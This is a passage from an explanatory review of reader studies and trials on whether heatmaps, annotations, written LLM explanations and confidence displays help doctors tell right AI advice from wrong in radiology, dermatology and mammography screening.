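| With explanation B | 75% | 30% | 74 |

Explanations A and B each add six correct decisions. A only makes doctors more likely to follow the advice, while B helps them tell good advice from bad. If the system moved to a hospital where half its advice was wrong, doctors would make 65 correct decisions with the advice alone, 65 with explanation A and about 73 with explanation B.

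A hospital therefore cannot tell from a gain in accuracy which kind of explanation it has bought, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out. The paper cites several studies in which explanations made people follow AI advice more without making them any better at spotting errors. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Reader studies are most informative when they report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

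### Two earlier experiments

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in JAMA with 457 US hospital clinicians. The participants read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at a chest X-ray for each, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the advice came with heatmaps.

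The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps could have helped clinicians notice that a model was relying on something irrelevant, but most of the harm remained. Few hospital clinicians read X-rays for a living, so specialists might have made better use of the heatmaps.

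In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 113 US radiologists to read 50 chest X-rays with either an AI score alone or the same score and a heatmap. Seven of the X-rays showed a lung lesion. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap.

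Sensitivity was 90.4% in both groups, so the heatmaps did not help radiologists find more lesions. The improvement came entirely from specificity, which works out at about 68% with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap. Each radiologist raised roughly 14 false alarms on the 43 healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 10 with them. This reduction matters because each false alarm might send a healthy person for a CT scan.

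The radiologists' responses to right and wrong outputs are more revealing:

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 30.1 | 32.9 |

Heatmaps increased acceptance of both kinds of output, and the gap between them hardly widened. This seems to fit explanation A much better than explanation B. The second row is uncertain, though, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the X-rays (two missed lesions and three false alarms). One or two images could therefore account for the change.

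In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues say that heatmaps helped experts follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. This fits their other experiment better, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected circuit boards. With heatmaps, the workers followed 98.6% of correct outputs, up from 93.5%, and overruled 96.9% of wrong ones, up from 86.4%. A worker can usually see from the highlighted spot whether a component is missing, but a radiologist may still be unsure about a faint shadow, particularly after the roughly ten seconds participants typically spent on each X-ray.

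Senoner and colleagues also suggest why an earlier study found a smaller benefit from explanations, of 1.5 points. Its participants had also seen biased explanations, which could have reduced their trust in the AI. These details match the JAMA experiment, where the gain from standard advice was 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. If they are right, a heatmap's benefit depends partly on whether doctors have recently seen the system make mistakes.

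### Brain bleeds and the cost of ignoring good advice

A crossover trial published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026 used marks on the scan instead of heatmaps. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (trainees or doctors from other specialties) looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan once without AI, once with plain AI advice and once with advice and annotations, in separate sessions and in random order. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, the advice was right in 80% of cases.

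Underreliance reduced overall performance more than overreliance did, but participants may still have been poor at resisting wrong advice, since they received much less of it. In each session with AI, a participant received about 40 pieces of correct advice and 10 pieces of wrong advice. Someone who rejected 15% of the correct advice would make six mistakes, while someone who accepted half of the wrong advice would make five.

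The balance would be different for a doctor who sees only flagged patients. At a prevalence of 2%, four in five flags from the brain-bleed detector described earlier would be false, so the doctor would have four times as many opportunities to wrongly accept a flag as to wrongly reject one. The trial tested advice on all scans, so its result does not show that doctors who see only flagged patients should accept more flags.

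The two errors also differ in their effect on the patient. A doctor who misses a bleed despite correct advice might have missed it without the AI too, in which case the patient has lost a possible benefit but is no worse off. A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice has done harm that would not have happened without the AI. Hospitals deciding whether to introduce a system should count these errors separately, because a total of "wrong decisions" doesn't distinguish them. Neither does a measure of overreliance that includes mistakes the doctor would have made alone.

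The trial is harder to use as evidence about explanations because its most prominent result compares correct, annotated advice with no AI at all. That result includes the benefit of the advice itself and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. It is an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy, which would raise a reader from 75% correct (odds of 3 to 1) to about 85% (odds of 5.5 to 1).

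Comparing annotated with plain advice would isolate the effect of the annotations. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an early summary of what appears to be the same trial, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. They give no figure for the improvement over plain advice. Yesil gives a figure only for usefulness, which participants rated 0.12 points higher with annotations. The trial supports annotations as a remedy for underreliance, but these results don't show whether annotations also made wrong advice harder to reject, and so whether they help doctors tell right advice from wrong.

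Another experiment with head CT scans suggests that the concern is reasonable. Novak (2026) tested a commercial tool that highlights suspected abnormalities. Thirty readers examined 150 scans with and without it. With the tool, sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had an abnormality, readers using the tool would find about seven more of them and raise about 50 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile in an emergency department, where a missed bleed can be fatal and a senior radiologist can quickly review the scan, but it would not be if each false alarm led to an invasive test. No readers were shown the AI's opinion without highlighting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the opinion.

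### When the AI marks nothing

A radiologist can check an area that an AI system has marked wrongly, but a lesion the system misses has no mark to prompt a check. Yan Chen and colleagues examined both kinds of error in a pilot study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that outlines suspicious areas and scores each one. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 cases without cancer.

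On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. On the healthy mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Missing marks seem to have misled readers more than false marks did.

The low starting figure of 21% shows that most of the falsely marked mammograms had already looked suspicious to readers working alone. One normal mammogram had three marks, two with scores of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. A modest score on an area that looked worrying may have reassured them. If so, the score was the useful information, and the outline only showed which area it referred to.

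Another possible explanation for both results is that the readers became less willing to call anything cancer in the second round, which would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. This remains possible because everyone read without AI first. Reading half the mammograms with AI first would have helped to separate the effect of the tool from that of repetition.

Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less carefully. On scans where the tool missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. AuntMinnie also reports that each fixation was shorter on these scans (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, attributes the shorter fixations to the falsely marked scans. These changes are much too small to explain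 the 32-point fall in sensitivity by themselves. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers but judged them probably harmless because the tool had not marked them.

A clearer outline or a more faithful heatmap could help a radiologist dismiss a false mark, but neither will point to a cancer that the network failed to detect. Lowering the tool's threshold for marking an area would catch some of these cancers, but it would also add marks. Readers took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

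### Heatmaps and deliberately altered advice

The most encouraging result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The advice used a scale like BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category to create plausible errors.

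The radiologists saw some of the advice before making their own assessment and some of it afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results for the altered recommendations:

| When the advice appeared | Followed wrong advice, no heatmap | Followed wrong advice, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's assessment | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
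| After the radiologist's assessment | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps do not seem to have achieved this by making the radiologists suspicious of everything, because accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with advice and heatmaps. Taken at face value, this result fits explanation B.

The way the researchers created the errors casts doubt on that reading. They changed the recommendation after the network had produced it, so the heatmap still reflected the original output unless they changed that too. For example, if the network recommended a biopsy for a suspicious mass and the researchers lowered the category to "probably benign", the heatmap would still highlight the mass. A radiologist who looked there would have good reason to reject the altered advice.

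A genuine error would usually come with no such clue. If the network itself had misclassified the mass as a harmless cyst, the heatmap would reflect that mistake. It is unclear from AuntMinnieEurope's account whether the researchers altered the heatmaps to match. If they did not, the study mainly shows that radiologists notice when two parts of a display disagree. Noticing this could help them catch a software fault that garbles the recommendation, but the study would then provide little evidence about errors in the network.

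Another problem is that heatmaps always came last, after each radiologist had read the same 200 mammograms twice. At least a month separated the sessions, which should have weakened any memory of individual images. But the radiologists had spent a phase with an AI system that was wrong at least three times in ten, and may have learned to question it. Some of the fall from 36.1% to 17.8% could therefore be due to practice. The crossover trial avoided this by randomising the order.

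The size of the effect is also uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the study gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for following wrong advice shown first, while the raw counts give about 0.38. The adjusted figure implies a smaller benefit than "roughly half". With only two radiologists at each level of experience, comparisons between levels are even less certain. Without heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the wrong advice shown first and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%, a difference of seven decisions out of 60.

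Reading the scan first gave the radiologists little protection, since the two figures without heatmaps are almost the same. The second figure may understate the problem, because it includes only cases in which a radiologist gave up a correct first assessment. If the first assessments were right 86% of the time, the radiologists gave up about 39% of the correct ones. Kempt and Nagel suggest that software should respond only after the doctor has reached a diagnosis. That would at least leave a record of the doctor's original view, but on this evidence the doctor may well abandon that view.

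### Comparisons with earlier scans

Prototype models instead show readers similar parts of earlier patients' scans. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested one with nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician, who estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images at each of the study's three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant.

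With only ten participants, this result cannot show that explanations do not work, although it is often read that way. Using the paper's own method of comparison, the data are compatible with explanations reducing the error by more than six days or increasing it by nearly four. As in the mammography study, explanations always came last, so practice may have contributed to any improvement.

The effect of explanations also varied widely between people. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, while others got worse. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit, but a study of ten people could detect only a very strong pattern. The group's confidence rose slightly at each stage, even when adding explanations did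 not clearly improve its accuracy.

Nicolson and colleagues defined reliance for a task with a numerical answer. Participants overrelied if they followed the model when their own estimate was closer to the truth, and underrelied if they ignored the model when its estimate was closer. With explanations, underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. They also estimated by eye, whereas sonographers normally take measurements.

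Underreliance was thus the worse error here, as it was with the head CT scans. In both experiments, the AI was right often enough that ignoring it was usually a mistake. Chen's mammography study deliberately included many AI errors (28 of the 60 cases), and readers there did much worse because they trusted the tool when it flagged nothing. Whether underreliance or overreliance is more dangerous depends on how good the AI is compared with the doctor on the scans in question, which a hospital can measure.

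### Why the results conflict

The experiments tested different kinds of help, against different alternatives, with AI systems that made mistakes at very different rates:

| Experiment | Help shown | Compared with | AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Heatmap | Score alone | 10% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Annotation | No AI; plain advice | 20% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Grad-CAM heatmap | No AI; plain advice | At least 30% |
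| Chen and colleagues | Outlines with scores | No AI | 47% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Similar parts of earlier scans | No AI; prediction alone | Average error of 9.4 days |

The kind of help probably matters most. A doctor can check an outline around a suspected bleed by looking for blood inside it. A heatmap can't be checked this way, because a bright patch over normal lung does not prove the network wrong. The factory workers' heatmaps were closer to outlines, since they highlighted places where a product differed from a faultless one. Those workers also showed the best discrimination of any group in these experiments.

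Senoner and colleagues object that some earlier experiments used experts' annotations as a stand-in for AI explanations, so they cannot show whether real explanations help. The criticism is fair, and the problem also affects hospitals that want only accurate marks, not explanations. Experiments with experts' annotations may exaggerate the benefit of marks, because an expert who knows the diagnosis will outline the right place, while a commercial tool will sometimes outline the wrong one.

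The same heatmap could look excellent in one experiment and useless in another if the AI's error rate differed, even if doctors behaved in the same way. In Senoner and colleagues' study, heatmaps made radiologists 9.7 points more likely to follow a correct output and 6.9 points more likely to follow a wrong one. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, heatmaps would therefore add about eight correct decisions per 100 scans. They would add about five if it is wrong 30% of the time, and only one if it is wrong half the time. Above an error rate of roughly 58%, heatmaps would do more harm than good, though doctors would probably become more cautious well before that point.

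Many studies also lack the comparison that would isolate the effect of the explanation. A study that compares marked advice with no AI, as Novak's did, measures the combined effect of the advice and the marks. When the control group sees plain advice, the effect is usually smaller, because the advice alone accounts for much of the benefit. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, predictions reduced the error by 7.8 days and explanations by a further 1.4. Reporting only the total of 9.2 days would have made the explanations seem much more effective than they were.

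The people who gain most from a correct mark on an image may also be the least able to reject a wrong one. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 experiment with 223 physicians, found that annotations clearly helped doctors from other specialties, while radiologists improved only slightly because they could find most of the abnormalities alone. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it could not test whether the less expert doctors would have followed wrong annotations just as readily. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diseases in which a language model gave advice, and non-experts tended to accept wrong advice that clinicians caught.

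Explanations may also help more when participants learn how each case turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Explanations were associated with better joint results in studies that gave participants this feedback and worse results in studies that did not. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one. A radiologist who learns that the last three bright patches near the collarbone were false alarms can discount the fourth.

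### What reader studies cannot show about practice

Reader studies contain far more disease than most clinics see. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane and colleagues' study showed cancer, as did 40 of the 60 in Chen's, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has it in ordinary screening. Researchers need this many cancers to get results from a manageable number of scans. But readers who see cancer every few minutes may search harder than they would at the end of a normal day, and call more things suspicious. The rates at which readers follow wrong advice in these studies are therefore more useful for comparing two displays than for predicting how many patients a hospital will harm.

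The decisions are also simpler than real ones. The radiologists who looked for lung lesions had to answer yes or no. In a hospital, they could have compared the X-ray with an older one, read the patient's history or asked for a CT scan. An experiment that records only the diagnosis doesn't show whether a false flag would have led to a CT scan or to an unnecessary operation.

Flags that nobody can verify are particularly hard to study in reader experiments, because researchers need to know the right answer. Senoner and colleagues took their X-rays from CheXpert, a collection whose labels come from radiologists' readings. If the AI had detected a real tumour that no radiologist could see, the experiment would have counted its output as a false alarm and scored anyone who overruled it as correct. Chen's study had a better standard for at least some healthy mammograms, which three years of follow-up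 had confirmed as normal. Surgery may be the only way to find out whether a faint brain lesion like those MELD Graph marks is real, so a study would include few of the patients whose doctors decided not to operate.

Most experiments also last only a few hours spread over several sessions, which is too short to show what happens after a year. Doctors might get better at rejecting a tool's errors as they learn how it behaves, or they might see so many correct outputs that they stop checking. Some benefits found in reader studies may not appear in hospitals. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a prospective study of 9,954 head CT scans at one medical centre, in which AI did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy in detecting bleeds. Those radiologists worked in their usual conditions with the patient's records, and may have had less room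 to improve than the trainees and non-specialists who made up most of the crossover trial.

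## Experiments with written explanations and confidence displays

An AI system can also support its answer with a written explanation or a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In experiments, written explanations have made lay people follow AI advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Doctors seem to resist wrong advice better, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Few experiments have tested whether confidence displays improve doctors' decisions, and the most striking result comes from a conference abstract.

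### Three formats of advice for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patient cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with advice from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three formats. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no justification. Another saw a differential diagnosis, here a list of five possible diagnoses with the most likely first and a short justification for each. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

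| Format | Advice that was right | Gain over no advice (percentage points) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than radiologists working alone. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7.

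Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes therefore holds only in comparison with the list. The step-by-step group did better than the single-diagnosis group partly because they accepted slightly more of the right advice, and partly because they received more of it. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The extra case could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point difference, though probably less, since some radiologists would have got it right anyway.

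The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group was still ahead. When they kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy in those cases was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% with no advice. These percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, which is too few to rule out a real benefit.

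The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of alternatives. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong. The mistakes in the list may also have been more tempting than those in the other formats, which were wrong on fewer cases. A more accurate model than the early 2024 version of GPT-4 used in the study would make fewer mistakes for radiologists to follow, and the researchers think a list might then work well.

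*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. It argues that step-by-step text resembles human thought and so makes a model seem like an authority to defer to, even though the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. The experiment with radiologists doesn't support such a broad recommendation, because the reasoning did not make them follow wrong advice more often than a single diagnosis did. The warning applies better to people who cannot check the text against the image.

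### The public and physicians judging skin conditions

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Participants saw its answer in one of four displays, and the table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

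| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the plain answer and score, they raised results by 4.8 points when the AI was correct and lowered them by 6.5 when it was incorrect. They came out best overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the public reacted the same way to a worse system, the advantage over the plain answer and score would disappear once the system was wrong about 42% of the time.

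A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to fit the classifier's answer, so they were not a record of how the classifier reached it. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can also be asymmetrical. A dermatologist would know this, but a lay reader would probably take the remark as confirmation of the diagnosis.

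In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing written explanations raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference between the two displays could easily be due to chance.

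Wrong AI answers hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resistance to bad advice. However, the physicians started at only 11.5%, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Members of the public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

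The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, those who were never right when the AI was wrong. More medical students than physicians fell into this group, which fits the idea that expertise protects against deferring to a wrong AI. But the measure partly reflects how hard the task was. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would get two photographs wrong 78% of the time, and so be counted as deferential. Reporting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as the radiology experiment did, would have been more informative.

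Written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could matter in a clinic, where a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order a biopsy or refer the patient.

Specialists may gain more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

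Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their experiments, the order made no difference to final accuracy, but more physicians deferred to the AI when a written explanation came first. Spitzer and colleagues lean toward showing the AI's suggestion early, citing research in which early suggestions helped doctors and late ones had little effect. An early suggestion can bring up a disease that the doctor would not have considered, but it can also stop the doctor from considering others. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the doctor more often overlooks a diagnosis or gives up a correct one.

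### Used-car buyers and wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates the effects of right and wrong advice more cleanly, but its participants were not clinicians. They were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time.

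Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore improved overall accuracy without making errors easier to catch. Heatmaps produced the same pattern among radiologists reading chest X-rays.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, while those who saw just the combined verdict rejected 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A medical system that reported separate verdicts from a scan and from the patient's history could mislead doctors in the same way, particularly if one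 model produced both. Doctors know more about disease than most car buyers know about prices, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

### What calibration means

A confidence score is only useful if it matches how often the system is right. A system is calibrated if, among all the flags it scores at 80%, about 80% are correct, and the same holds at every other score:

P(flag is correct | score = s) = s

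To test whether confidence scores match accuracy, a hospital can group past flags by score and count how many in each group were correct. If flags with scores around 80% were correct only 65% of the time, the hospital could adjust the display to show 65%.

A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If six in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, a program that gives every woman a score of 0.6% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help separate the women who have cancer from those who don't.

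Calibration can fail when the patients change. In the specialist clinic from the first section, 69% of the imaginary system's flags are correct, so a display that reads "69%" is calibrated. Where only 2% of patients have the disease, it should read 16%, but the doctor couldn't tell that from the screen. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct for this. A new scanner or an unfamiliar kind of patient is harder to correct for, because it can also change the system's sensitivity and specificity.

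Language models can also state their confidence in words or as a score out of ten. This statement is itself generated text, and the model may not have learned to match it to its error rate. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models that explained radiology reports to patients. A self-rating of at least eight out of ten accompanied 61.5% of the safety-critical errors made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% of those made by GPT-4o mini and all of those made by Grok. A high self-rating therefore did not rule out a dangerous mistake. However, these figures do not measure calibration, because a model that rates itself highly on nearly every answer will also do so on its errors.

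### Rule in, rule out or use your own judgement

Doctors may find it hard to know what to do with a score of 62%. A three-zone scheme turns the score into an instruction. Radiologists can rely on the AI's positive result in the rule-in zone and its negative result in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone between them, they should use their own judgement.

Developers have to decide where each zone begins. A wider rule-out zone saves radiologists more work but misses more cancers. Developers usually choose the boundary after training the model, whereas *TRUST* (2026) builds the rule for dismissing a mammogram into the training. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) finds that zones can improve radiologists' performance even when the AI is no more accurate than they are. This is possible because an AI that makes many errors when its scores are in the middle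 of the range may make very few when they are at the extremes, and those few may not be the errors a radiologist would make.

Manisha Bahl and colleagues tested a three-zone scheme for mammograms and presented the results at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) gives the main figures. Negative predictive value is how often readers are right when they call a patient healthy.

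| How radiologists read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three-zone scheme | 95% | 94.6% |

The summary at the top of Hall's article gives the sensitivity as 93%, but 95% fits the other results better. At 95%, readers would have missed 5 of every 100 cancers, and the negative predictive value of 94.6% would mean that they correctly cleared about 88 healthy mammograms for every 100 cancers. At 93%, they would have missed 7 and cleared about 123. Radiologists working alone cleared about 76, and an increase from 76 to 123 would be hard to reconcile with the finding that specificity did not differ significantly.

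The negative predictive values also show that cancer was far more common in the test set than in real screening, since a third of the mammograms that unaided radiologists called normal showed cancer. If 60 of 10,000 women had cancer, the sensitivities stayed the same, and readers correctly cleared 75% of healthy women, radiologists alone would miss 23 cancers and have a negative predictive value of 99.7%. With the zones, they would miss three, and the value would be 99.96%. Finding 20 more cancers would be a major improvement, but a hospital should not expect the 28-point rise in negative predictive value seen in the test set.

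The sensitivity result needs confirmation. Specificity, positive predictive value and the area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from healthy mammograms across all cut-offs, did not differ significantly. Readers may have found more cancers by calling more mammograms suspicious, and the study may have been too small to detect the extra false alarms. The conference abstract lacks the detail needed to rule that out, and Bahl says larger studies and more diverse patients are needed.

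There is better evidence that a confidence measure can identify the mammograms on which an AI system is less accurate. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of more than 40,000 past screening examinations, in which the AI was less accurate on those it marked as uncertain. Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated a system in which the AI decided alone when it was confident and two radiologists read the rest. This would have cut radiologists' workload by 38%. About 24 of every 1,000 women would have been called back and 6.6 would have had a cancer detected, almost the same as when radiologists read everything. (HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* mistakenly prints these rates as percentages.)

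The AI was also sometimes wrong when its certainty was high. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* includes the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The AI's negative result met the certainty cut-off for a decision without radiologists, so she would not have been recalled. One of the two radiologists also saw nothing suspicious, but the other did, which led to the diagnosis. A three-zone display would have indicated to both radiologists that they could rule out cancer. All the examinations came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, so the cut-off might not suit another hospital.

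### Reasons compared with scores

Unlike a confidence score of 90%, a written explanation can include claims that a doctor can check against the scan. But the stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its finding, and when the scan looks normal, there may be nothing to check them against.

A confidence score gives no reasons, but a hospital can test it more simply than a written explanation, by counting how many flags were correct. If 200 flags have scores of about 80%, roughly 160 should be correct. If only 140 are, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the hospital should recalibrate the system or stop showing the score.

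However, the count requires knowing which flags were right. For faint brain lesions, hospitals usually find out whether a flag was right only if the patient has surgery, and surgeons mostly operate when other tests support the flag. An audit of those patients would therefore make the scores look more accurate than they are for everyone else.

Zones are also least helpful for the flags that doctors find hardest to verify. MELD Graph marked three faint lesions, and a three-zone scheme would probably have put most of them in the uncertain zone. Doctors would then have been told to use their own judgement, but they had already failed to find the lesions that way.

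## Trials and hospital records of acting on flags

One randomised trial has followed patients to test whether they are better off when doctors act on a flag, which reader experiments cannot show. The trial used a risk score that came with no visible lesion, and offering MRI to the flagged women greatly reduced late diagnoses. The evidence on liver and pancreas flags is weaker, because it comes from hospitals that used AI without a comparison group and from old scans on which nobody acted.

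### MRI after a normal mammogram

The ScreenTrustMRI trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm tested the breast cancer risk score mentioned in the first section. A tool called AISmartDensity calculates the score from mammograms that radiologists have read as normal. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the tool gave a high score to 4,555 of 59,810 women. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, and researchers randomly assigned them to an offer of MRI or to routine screening alone.

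The Lancet published the main result in November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" over 27 months was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. A failure meant a cancer found between screening rounds (an interval cancer), an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. In a trial of this size, these rates mean about three women in the MRI group and 17 in the other. Doctors would need to offer MRI to about 47 high-scoring women to avoid one failure.

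The score does not show where in the breast to look. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, explain that the score combines the outputs of three kinds of neural network. One estimates the risk that a woman who is healthy now will develop cancer within five years, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of cancer. The software averages the three results and adjusts for age.

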